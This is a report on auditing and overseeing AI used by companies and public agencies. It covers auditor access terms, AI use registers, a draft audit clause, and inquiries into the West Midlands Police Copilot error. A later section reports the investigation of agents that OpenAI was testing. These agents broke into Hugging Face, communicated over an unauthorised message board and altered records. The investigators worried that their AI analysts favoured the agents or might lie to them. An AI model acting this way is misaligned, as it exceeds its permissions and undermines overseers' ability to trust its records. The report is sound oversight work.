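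METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data as well as the internal report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company with a veto over publication could have kept the second finding private.

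Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from this review, and nearly everything an auditor learns inside a company is non-public. But under the approach to risk assessment that METR published in October, METR can disclose whether the company redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. In the four-company exercise, by contrast, METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note to readers.

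A company's right to withdraw silently is worse than any redaction. If one of five companies had withdrawn from METR's exercise after seeing a harsh private report, the public would have read a report on four companies without knowing that a fifth had taken part. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out. The companies with the most to hide also have the strongest reason to withdraw.

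OpenAI's ban on publishing results about its internal-only models is also hard to defend as a permanent rule. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Under Transluce's terms, the public will learn nothing from the pilot about those models. But the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. A similar arrangement would be useful for a benefits agency, because its board could read findings that are too sensitive to publish.

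Companies also want warning before publication. METR sent participants a courtesy draft a week ahead and made minor corrections, but did not need their approval. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings become public. This delay is sensible when attackers could use a finding to break in, but much less so when an agency has wrongly refused several hundred claims, because the claimants may have a deadline to appeal.

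### Reasons for limiting access, and replies

Companies have good reasons to limit auditors' access. Auditors can use a model's output probabilities to measure how strongly it favours a refusal, but competitors can use the same probabilities to help work out the model's size and design. Auditors who serve several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. An attacker could steal an auditor's list of ways round a model's safeguards and use it. Engineers also have to spend time on every visit setting up accounts, answering questions and supervising.

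Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar problems. The auditor can work through an interface, so the model never leaves the company's servers. Accounts can expire automatically, give access only to what the task requires and record every file the auditor opens. Non-disclosure agreements and secure reading rooms add protection. A single liaison officer and standard terms would save staff time.

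These replies are convincing for the two lower levels of access, since companies have already provided most of what those levels involve, though rarely all at once. They are weaker for full access to internals, because nobody had tested the safeguards at that level. Some of the tools for private access are still inefficient for very large computations, and one requires every party to be online at the same time.

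Attackers also target auditors. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Incidents like this are a reason to make auditors work on the company's own premises and equipment, as OpenAI does, but not a reason to limit what they can see there.

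Privacy matters more at the benefits agency than in most tests of a new model, because the call transcripts are sensitive. The auditor can read them without taking copies, and can leave names out of the report without weakening its findings. The supplier has no privacy reason to withhold its own test results or the history of its settings, since neither needs to contain personal details.

Refusing access also hurts the government as a customer. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments may soon struggle to verify safety claims about the models they buy for high-stakes uses.

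### What the law adds

All these arrangements depend on the companies' consent, but public authorities in Europe will not need it for high-risk systems. Article 74 of the EU AI Act entitles market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act, to full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as their work requires it. They can also obtain source code, but only if they give reasons, need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have already exhausted tests based on the data and documents or found them insufficient.

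Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, obtain documentation that the Act requires companies to keep, if they need it for their work. If the documents don't settle whether a system has infringed those rights, these bodies can ask a market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. An equality body that suspected the agency's assistant was unfairly refusing part-time workers could use these powers.

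Both articles give rights only to authorities, so they don't directly help a claimant's lawyer or a university researcher. The Act also doesn't require the supplier of a benefits system to produce most of this documentation before December 2027.

Public audit offices have older powers that lawmakers designed mainly to track money. In the United States, many federal contracts allow the Government Accountability Office to examine a contractor's records that directly relate to the contract, and to interview its employees about the transactions. The law does not require the contractor to create records it would not otherwise keep. If a supplier never logged which model version drafted the cleaner's refusal, the auditor's right to see its records would be of little use. It is also debatable whether the internals of a model that serves thousands of customers directly relate to any one contract.

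The newest American promises create no legal rights. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. This implements the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, and he finds this plausible. If a six-week pilot with company-approved staff is enough, an overseer who hears that a company has met the deadline will know that it has an auditor, but not what the auditor can see.

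Auditors also need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies in ways the science can't yet support, because the companies rarely make structured safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. A benefits agency can get such claims much more easily by requiring its supplier to state a detection rate and a false-positive rate for each type of error. An auditor can then test these rates with a few hundred seeded cases.

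### An access clause for the benefits agency

The agency's bargaining power over access is greatest before it signs, while the supplier still wants the contract. The time periods in this draft clause are starting points for negotiation, and the agency's lawyers would need to adapt the clause to national law. If the supplier built the assistant on another company's model, it may not have the right to grant some of this access, and the last item requires it to disclose that in advance.

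> **Access for independent audit**
>
> 1. "Auditor" means the public auditor, or anyone the public auditor or the Agency's board appoints. The Supplier may object to an individual only because of a specific security risk or conflict of interest, and the public auditor decides on the objection.
> 2. The Auditor sets the scope of each audit and may widen it at any time. The Auditor may publish any request the Supplier refuses.
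> 3. Within five working days of a request, the Supplier gives the Auditor the complete logs, the history of settings, instructions and model versions, and full reports and transcripts of the Supplier's own tests.
> 4. For at least 20 working days per audit, the Supplier lets the Auditor run test cases on every version in use and on any earlier version the Supplier can still obtain. The Supplier also provides enough computing capacity to search all the records. The contract price includes these costs, and the Agency or the public auditor pays the Auditor.
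> 5. The Auditor may speak privately with anyone who works on the system. The Supplier may not ask what they told the Auditor or penalise them for it.
> 6. The Auditor works on secure equipment and protects personal data. The Supplier may request redaction of personal data, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but may not request redaction because a finding is unfavourable. The Auditor decides on each request, marks each redaction and explains how it affects the conclusions. The Agency's board and the public auditor receive the full text.
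> 7. The Supplier sees the report ten working days before publication and may correct facts and add a reply, but may not prevent publication. The Auditor may hold back technical details of a security flaw for up to 90 days while the Supplier repairs it.
> 8. These rights continue for three years after the contract ends. The Supplier obtains the same rights from any company whose model it uses. Before signing, it lists in writing each right it cannot obtain.

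## Telling the public and the legislature where AI is used

Even an auditor with every right in that access clause will test only what somebody has thought to test. The cleaner knows that her pay dropped, and a welfare adviser who has met four claimants like her may suspect a pattern. But neither can ask about the 60-day limit on payslips if the agency has never disclosed it. Public disclosure lets affected people, journalists and legislators ask questions that nobody inside has asked. It also helps with the problem Niu raised, that a public record may show few AI failures only because outsiders couldn't look.

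An agency can disclose three different things:

- A *register* lists the AI systems the agency uses and what each one is for.
- An *individual notice* tells a person that AI contributed to a decision about them.
- *Published performance* shows how well a system works, for example its detection rate and false-positive rate.

A legislator could find the agency's assistant in a register, but the cleaner is unlikely to look there. She would see a notice in her refusal letter, but she wouldn't learn from it that several hundred other people had received the same letter. Published error rates might reveal that, if the agency broke them down by type of error.

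Some places already require notices in individual cases. California's SB 524 requires one in police reports. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, praise a 2016 French law that requires the government to tell people when it has used an algorithm to automate an administrative decision about them, and to let them appeal to a human. But according to Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, the US immigration service doesn't tell asylum applicants when software flags their application for extra scrutiny, and officers need special authorisation before they can raise what the software found.

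A notice also has to be specific, like the explanations Caputo proposes having AI write for claimants. The cleaner would find nothing to dispute in a notice that read only "AI helped to prepare this decision."

### The US Homeland Security inventory

US federal agencies reported 3,611 current or planned uses of AI for 2025, about 70 percent more than a year earlier. Federal law requires them to keep inventories of these uses and publish them where practicable. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets the detailed rules, including a new inventory every year and extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The VA's inspectorate said its own use of Copilot Chat was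 not high-impact.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put several safeguards in place for each high-impact system, including testing, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, a fail-safe and an appeal process. OMB told them to "safely discontinue" any system that did not meet these requirements.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which handles border control and immigration enforcement, published its inventory on 28 January. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, counted 238 entries. DHS classed 55 as high-impact and 134 as not high-impact. OMB's rules presumed that the other 49 were high-impact, but DHS had decided that they weren't. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that DHS's usual reason was that the AI only supported a decision and was not its principal basis.

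One of the 49 is ELITE, a tool made by Palantir for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). DHS describes its output as "normalized address data". The news site 404 Media obtained the user guide and reported that ELITE fills a map with potential deportation targets and scores how reliable each address is. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites later reporting and officers' sworn testimony indicating that ICE uses it to find "target rich" areas. Because DHS had published its description, outsiders could compare it with the testimony.

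The phrase "principal basis" is open to interpretation. DHS also exempts surveillance towers at the border, arguing that the AI only alerts agents to a person or vehicle. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal group critical of the administration, but the argument is sound and applies equally to the benefits agency. The monitor's score is the only check on most of the 94,625 files a month that it doesn't flag, even though the agency could say that the monitor decides nothing because reviewers judge every file they open.

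Some of the entries for high-impact systems had serious gaps. ICE began using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces and fingerprints, in May 2025. In January 2026 it still had no finished impact assessment, monitoring protocols, fail-safe or appeal process for the app. Under monitoring, an update dated 12 June reads "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the entry includes no monitoring results or performance rate. ICE also states that it doesn't test or evaluate the matching models, which another part of DHS operates. According to 404 Media, the app misidentified one woman twice during a raid. Readers can't tell from the inventory how common such errors are.

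Hendrix found that the risk management fields were more than 80 percent empty across the whole inventory. This figure overstates the problem because DHS did not class 183 of the entries, or 77 percent, as high-impact, and OMB does not hold those systems to the same standards as high-impact ones.

A system that is missing altogether is more worrying. According to Mackler, records that campaigners obtained through a lawsuit show ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. The DHS inspector general also found 66 uses that the department had left out of its public reporting without formal justification.

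DHS posted its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months after OMB's deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. DHS had filled in most of the missing safeguards, but it had also downgraded an identity app for travellers from high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted the risk information it had published for the app. ICE moved its licence-plate reader back to "pilot", which exempts it from most of the safeguards, and deleted its risk information too. The entry for a translation tool used in immigration interviews was much better, listing the vendor, the risks and what ICE was doing about them, but the tool had been in use for a year before the inventory listed it as in use.

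In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, concluded that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the minimal standards set by the Trump administration. They argue that the public can't assess the risks of particular systems from what DHS has published. In February the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had found that the January inventory contained the required information, but GAO was checking whether the information was there, a much easier test to pass. A complete entry can still be of no use to someone the app has misidentified. Even so, this was progress, since GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that 15 of the 20 agencies with AI uses to report had incomplete or inaccurate inventories.

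The missed deadline had few consequences that outsiders could see. Mobile Fortify was still in use in June. DHS had retired four tools by July, including one that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond, but its reasons are unclear. OMB's memorandum states that it creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a system that lacks the safeguards would have to sue under another law.

The revised DHS directive on AI, in force since September, now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its outright prohibitions, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but critics note that they never expire and that DHS doesn't have to tell Congress or the public about them. Unless DHS publishes its waivers, readers of the inventory won't know which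 rules still apply to a system.

### The British and European registers

The UK's register is smaller, with 125 published records in 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments and their associated public bodies in 2025. Each record has a plain-language summary for the public and a second tier of technical detail for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*.

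That is about half as many entries as DHS has on its own, but the comparison is weak evidence of how much AI each government uses. The UK met its target of publishing every relevant tool it had identified in departments by the end of 2025, but the target did not cover the departments' associated public bodies. The government's search page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, lists 37 organisations, nine of them local councils, and has only two police entries, so British citizens usually can't find out from the register whether their local police use AI. The page also has a category for retired tools, so a department can keep a record public after it stops using the system.

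Article 49 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers, including private ones, to register most high-risk systems in a database before putting them on the market, and requires public bodies to register their use of such systems. If a supplier decides that its system is not high-risk even though it falls within one of the listed uses, the Act as adopted in 2024 still requires the supplier to register it and summarise its reasons. DHS gave no reason for downgrading its app for travellers, and a rule like this would have required one.

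The public can't read the database's entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, which go into a secure section open only to the European Commission and national authorities. A journalist would therefore find it harder to discover a European equivalent of ELITE than the American original. A count of entries would not be meaningful yet, because the postponed rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

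### A fuller record for the courts

A court that hears the cleaner's case needs to know what the AI did with her claim. American courts normally review an agency's decision on the *administrative record*, the material the agency had when it made the decision. In her case, that might be little more than the payslip and the refusal, which are consistent with each other.

Caputo would expand this record with a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system an agency uses in a decision. The dossier would document the system's purpose, how the agency evaluated and monitors it, and which versions it has used. The benefits agency's dossier would contain the results of its tests with seeded cases, the dated history of settings, and its findings from the random sample. The dossier describes the system as a whole, so the court would also need the log entry for the cleaner's claim, including the transcript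 of her call and the assistant's draft.

Caputo also wants a rule on when an update to a system amounts to amending the rule that the system applies. For those updates, the agency would have to follow the legal procedure for changing a rule. Raising the payslip limit from 30 to 60 days, for example, changed which claims the agency refused, but the head of claims policy could do it in a settings menu without telling the public.

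Judges who can't assess an agency's technical work have often deferred to its expertise. Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", they would instead check that the agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. In the cleaner's case, a judge could ask whether the agency had tested the assistant on claimants who report a recent drop in pay, and what it did about the results. Caputo expects this approach to reduce the overall burden on agencies and courts, because one evaluation of a system can support thousands of decisions.

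The danger is that judges, like Power's auditors, end up confirming that a check took place without learning much about the decisions. A good average score could also become the agency's best defence against someone whose case the system got wrong. A 99.5 percent accuracy rate does not show that the assistant was right about the cleaner. Courts would need to treat the audit as a reason to trust the system in general and still look at the individual file.

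### Objections to disclosure

People may use what an agency publishes to game its systems. Job applicants already rewrite their CVs to suit screening software. But if a claimant learns about the payslip limit and sends a newer payslip, the agency makes a better decision. Gaming is a greater concern with the monitor, because someone planning a false claim would like to know what produces a low score. The agency can publish its rules and overall error rates, and show the scoring method and the detection rates for particular kinds of fraud only to the public auditor. Its random sample also protects against gaming, because no claimant can influence which files it includes.

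Security is a legitimate reason to leave information out, and all these registers allow for it. OMB's memorandum excludes national security systems entirely. Mackler objects that DHS decides for itself which of its systems are too sensitive to list. An independent body could review those decisions, and the agency could at least publish how many systems it has withheld.

The time it takes to write an entry is a weaker objection when a system affects many people. Even if an official spent a full week on the monitor's entry, that would be about 4 percent of the 900 hours needed to read one month's alerts. Most of the content would come from tests and logs the agency should have anyway. Hundreds of minor office tools need only a line each.

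The best-supported objection is that nobody reads the entries. Sanders and Schneier note that most descriptions in the federal inventory are one sentence long and that few citizens would come across them. Australia has required its agencies to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are hard to find or uninformative.

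A register doesn't need many readers, though. One welfare academic was enough to expose the errors in Deloitte's report. FedScoop noticed what DHS had deleted by comparing two versions of the inventory, and Hendrix's site, Tech Policy Press, built a public tool for making such comparisons. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a similar project that saves successive versions of the Australian statements and shows what has changed. Agencies could make this easier by keeping old versions online. They could also print a link to the system's entry in every decision letter and send new entries to their legislative oversight committees. If a committee had to approve a system before the agency used it, as Green proposes, at least the committee's staff would have a reason to read the entry.

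### Two register entries for the benefits agency's monitor

These two entries describe the same monitor in the same month. The test results are invented but consistent with the error rates used earlier.

| Field | Uninformative entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Supports quality assurance of benefits decisions | Scores all 100,000 monthly decisions for risk of error and flags the riskiest for review |
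| Role of staff | Staff make all final decisions | Two reviewers read 1,800 of the 5,375 flagged files and found 134 bad decisions. Nobody read the other 3,575 |
| Testing | Complete | Caught 320 of 400 seeded errors, but only 9 of the 60 that showed up only in a phone call. Wrongly flagged 5 percent of sound files |
| Monitoring | Sufficient protocols are in place | Reviewers found one bad decision in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged files, so there could be up to about 530 among all unflagged files |
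| Built-in rules | Configured in line with agency policy | Treats payslips as current for 60 days. The limit was 30 days until 2 March |
| Earlier versions of this entry | None available | All available, with a reason for each change |

Everything in the uninformative entry could be true. A legislator who read it could ask whether the agency was satisfied with its monitor, and the agency would say yes.

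With the useful entry, the legislator can do some arithmetic. The reviewers found 134 bad decisions in 1,800 files, or about 7.4 percent. If they picked those files in no particular order, the 3,575 files that nobody read should contain about 266 more:

3,575 × 134 / 1,800 ≈ 266

The legislator can then ask why the agency leaves roughly 266 wrong decisions a month uncorrected after its software has flagged them, and what it would cost to hire enough reviewers. The agency can't answer these questions by saying that staff make all final decisions.

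The test results also raise the question of why the monitor misses 51 of the 60 errors that are apparent only from a phone call. The welfare adviser with four clients like the cleaner might not follow the statistics, but would recognise the line about payslips and could ask how many people the agency has refused because of it since 2 March.

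## Reconstructing decisions after something has gone wrong

Suppose the cleaner appeals and wins, and the welfare adviser's question about other refusals reaches the legislature, which orders an inquiry. The inquiry starts from a known bad outcome and works back to the decisions behind it. By then the people involved have reasons to defend what they did, and some of the evidence may be close to its deletion date. The work has six steps:

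1. Fix the question, including the dates it covers and what it leaves out.
2. Secure the records before anyone deletes or changes them.
3. Establish how complete the records are.
4. Rebuild the sequence of events.
5. Test the resulting account against evidence that could contradict it.
6. State what the inquiry could not find out.

A good question for the benefits agency is how many claimants it has refused since 2 March because it treated an old payslip as proof of current income, and who approved that rule. Asking whether the assistant worked properly would be less useful, because the agency could truthfully answer that the assistant followed its settings.

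If the agency normally deletes call recordings once the time for an appeal has passed, it has to suspend deletion on the first day. It should also ask the supplier to preserve version 4.2 of the model, because nobody can rerun the refused claims without it.

To check whether the log is complete, the inquiry needs a second record that the assistant did not make. It could draw 100 refusal letters at random from the mailing records and look for each one in the log. If six are missing, the log probably lacks between 3 and 12 percent of all refusals.

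The inquiry can then put the rule change, the calls and the approvals in order by date. To test whether the new limit caused the refusals, it can run the same claims through the assistant again with the old 30-day limit. If the assistant still refuses most of them without asking for a newer payslip, something else is wrong. The inquiry should say that it can't fairly compare these refusals with those from before the agency recorded calls, because nobody knows what those claimants told the caseworkers.

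### What METR and OpenAI agreed

An inquiry into AI agents follows the same steps, but with far more material. For example, METR worked with Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, to investigate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings and explains unusually fully how far readers should trust them. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their report on 26 August.

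The two sides fixed the question first. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

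OpenAI asked for the last question. It was reasonable, because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs in the test were impossible to break into by the required method.

The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. It also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how extensive the security damage was, and how good the company's own investigation and planned repairs were.

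The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they asked for data and OpenAI chose how to extract it. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators couldn't test their account by giving the same model a similar task.

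OpenAI allowed the report to describe the scope and terms of the work, but could remove any other non-public information. The private version of the report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30, so it paraphrases some of the rest. According to the investigators, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the report. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided the computing credits for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

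### How complete the records were

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Like the benefits agency's high-scoring files, this collection couldn't show what the search had missed. The investigators pointed out this limitation in a draft, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search for any agent that had used a particular message board during the incident. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 different transcripts.

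The second main source was the message board, which the agents had used without permission to communicate with one another. OpenAI supplied 1.2 million entries from it. Most were fragments of files, and the investigators pieced them together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

The investigators checked the agents' transcripts against the messages on the board. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. If their collection had contained only half of the agents' activity, they would have failed to find the author of about half the messages. From this test they concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, however, so they estimated that they had records of a bit over 90 percent of that activity.

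If investigators can trace 92 of 100 sampled messages, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 96 percent. That range is narrow enough to show that they are not missing half the messages, but they could still be missing an important agent. The test also can't detect messages that agents sent by other routes, since the sample came from the board. The investigators found evidence of such messages and judged from the transcripts that they were a small minority, relying in part on an OpenAI estimate that they had not carefully checked.

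The agents had also altered some of the records. The investigators found only small, obvious changes but could not rule out subtler ones.

To establish the order of events, the investigators had to estimate when individual actions happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

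### A thousand pages of analysis by AI

Most of the transcripts were many millions of tokens long, and a token is about three-quarters of a word. Suppose the average was only two million tokens, or 1.5 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each transcript and 130,000 hours for all 1,300, which is more than 70 years of full-time work. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, software could in principle go through the same text once in under seven minutes.

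The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents built on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed further agents. These analysts searched for patterns and picked out short passages for people to inspect. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. People checked what they could, but a message or a line of reasoning made little sense without the surrounding text. For example, until their third visit, the investigators thought a recurring term in the messages referred to a phase of a project, when it was actually an agent's name.

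Wijk and colleagues give three reasons for caution about this method. The first is that the AI analysts made errors. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect there are other mistakes they have not caught.

They also found that the analysts tended to favor the agents they were studying. In one case, an analyst described an agent's conduct without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI analyst review the conduct, the second analyst suggested that the first had made the conduct sound too worrying. Both analysts were the same model, so the second opinion did not protect against the bias and may have added to it.

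The third concern is that the analysts might have lied. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model the investigators were using as analysts. The investigators noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have detected any.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The investigators could use the message board's entries to check how many agents had used it. They also found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test worked, rather than stealing its answers. That finding depends more on which passages the AI analysts selected and how they summarised them. The agents' written reasoning supports the finding, and people read some of that reasoning directly, but an overseer should treat the finding as less certain than the counts.

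Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But they had only six days, and they judge that a similar investigation in that time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. Without it, they could have read only a few transcripts closely, and would have had little idea whether those were typical.

### A police force that did not know it had used AI

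At OpenAI, everyone knew from the start that AI agents had carried out the attack. West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, twice wrongly told Parliament that it had not used AI in a disputed piece of work.

The dispute began on 16 October 2025, when a safety advisory group decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham. The group, convened by the city council, followed the recommendation of the police. The police set out their reasons in a written report for a further meeting on 24 October. In it, they stated that Maccabi Tel Aviv's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United in November 2023, but no such match had taken place.

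The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, which scrutinises policing, held an inquiry. At its hearing on 1 December, Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, pointed out that West Ham had played a Greek club on the day in question. Committee members then asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, where the claim had come from, and they returned to the question on 6 January. UK Parliament has published transcripts of both sessions.

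| Date | What the chief constable was answering | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | An MP's suggestion that the force had done an AI search | "No, not at all"; the error came from searching social media |
| During the police inspectorate's review | Inspectors' inquiries about how the force prepared the report | The force had not used AI tools |
| 6 January 2026 | Whether he still maintained that the force had used no AI | Yes: "We do not use AI"; an officer had searched Google |
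| 6 January 2026 | Whether that meant the AI function on Google | He had been told that it was just a Google search |
| 12 January 2026 | His own earlier evidence, which he wrote to correct | The error came from Microsoft Copilot |

The force gave the press the same assurance. The JC's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban* quotes the force as saying that someone had made "a simple internet search" without using AI.

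The truth came out because of the inspectorate's review, which the Home Secretary had commissioned. In his letter of correction, quoted in PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*, Guildford wrote that he had learned of Copilot's role on Friday 9 January, while the force was preparing its response to the inspectors. Cooke (2026) reports in the chief inspector's interim letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, that another interviewee had contradicted the chief constable, telling inspectors clearly that the match came from a Copilot search and calling it "an AI hallucination".

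Another letter from Guildford (2026) traces how the error spread. The force's intelligence manager ran the Copilot search on 5 September and emailed the results that day to the silver commander, the officer in charge of tactics. The commander noted them in the plan for the match, and the intelligence manager repeated them at a planning meeting on 17 September. The false match then went into the written report of 23 October. Nobody checked it against a list of West Ham's results in the seven weeks between the search and the report.

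### How much the AI error mattered

The written report containing the invented match cannot have caused the ban, because the safety group had made its decision a week earlier. Cooke found that the police's spoken briefing on the day of the decision did not include the later report's inaccuracies. But the false match had been in the force's plans since September, and Cooke assumes the commanders had the inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban.

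Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and attributes only one, the nonexistent match, to Copilot. Most of the others exaggerated how badly Maccabi Tel Aviv fans had behaved at a match in Amsterdam in 2024. For example, the report accused them of throwing members of the public into a river, but Dutch police said the only person thrown in was a Maccabi supporter. Cooke concludes that confirmation bias led the force to give too much weight to evidence that fitted what it already believed.

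The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), published in February, suggests that AI played a larger part. The committee had seen confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It believed some of this information was in a letter the police sent to the safety group on 10 October, before the ban. The public can't inspect that evidence, so it is hard to tell which exaggerations came from Copilot and which from people. The published documents support the conclusion that AI supplied false material to a force that was too ready to believe it, but they do not show that the safety group would have decided differently without the AI.

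Poor records made other questions impossible to answer. Nobody recorded an important source, an online meeting with Dutch police commanders on 1 October, and the West Midlands officer who attended disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email eight days later. The force's report put the number of Dutch police deployed at 5,000, but according to the force's own records, the Dutch had told it about 2,000. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that the number was 1,200 and they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a different match, in Paris. Guildford described the 5,000 as a "professional assumption" about several days of policing. Cooke showed that no evidence supported the report's figure, but could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said at the meeting.

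The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence on 6 January. It also understood that others in the force knew by then, and criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" about a question he had already faced in December.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales, has not yet determined who was personally at fault. It opened its investigation on 19 January and announced in an August update that it was investigating the conduct of three officers, a member of staff and Guildford, who had retired by then (IOPC, 2026). It alleges that the staff member obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

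### Which earlier measures would have helped

The METR investigators had more records than they could read, while in the West Midlands case the missing fact could have been stated in one line of an email. Different measures taken beforehand would have helped in each case.

OpenAI's transcripts would have been easier to use if each action had its own timestamp in a fixed field. It was more important to test the AI analysts, which was not done. The investigators could have put known events into copies of some transcripts and counted how many the analysts reported, much as the benefits agency tested its monitor with seeded cases. They had little time for this because they were on site for only six days. A company that expects to need such an investigation could prepare the test cases in advance and give them to the outside investigators.

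A model from another developer might also have been less likely to adopt the agents' point of view, but OpenAI would be reluctant to send its models' raw reasoning to a competitor. OpenAI could avoid that problem by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. That model would probably be less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would only need to check a sample of Sol's conclusions.

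In the West Midlands, the most useful measure would have been a rule that staff name any AI tool they use and keep its original output, as California now requires for police reports. If the email of 5 September had ended with "Source: Microsoft Copilot, not checked", the silver commander would have had a reason to look up the match, and the chief constable could have answered the committee correctly in December. Linking each claim in the report to its source would have had much the same effect.

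A public register of AI systems would probably not have helped, because a force can register only the tools it knows about, and the committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. National guidance has a similar limit. In a written answer in *Police* that February, the policing minister, Jones (2026), noted that every chief constable had signed a covenant on AI and that chief constables decide which tools their forces deploy. Neither arrangement does much about staff who use an AI assistant without asking.

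The force responded by suspending Copilot, and Police Oracle (2026) reported in March that the suspension was still in place. This prevents Copilot from causing the same mistake again. But if staff can still paste in search results without noting their source, the next invented fact may come from an AI summary at the top of an ordinary search page. The committee's chair was asking about this on 6 January.

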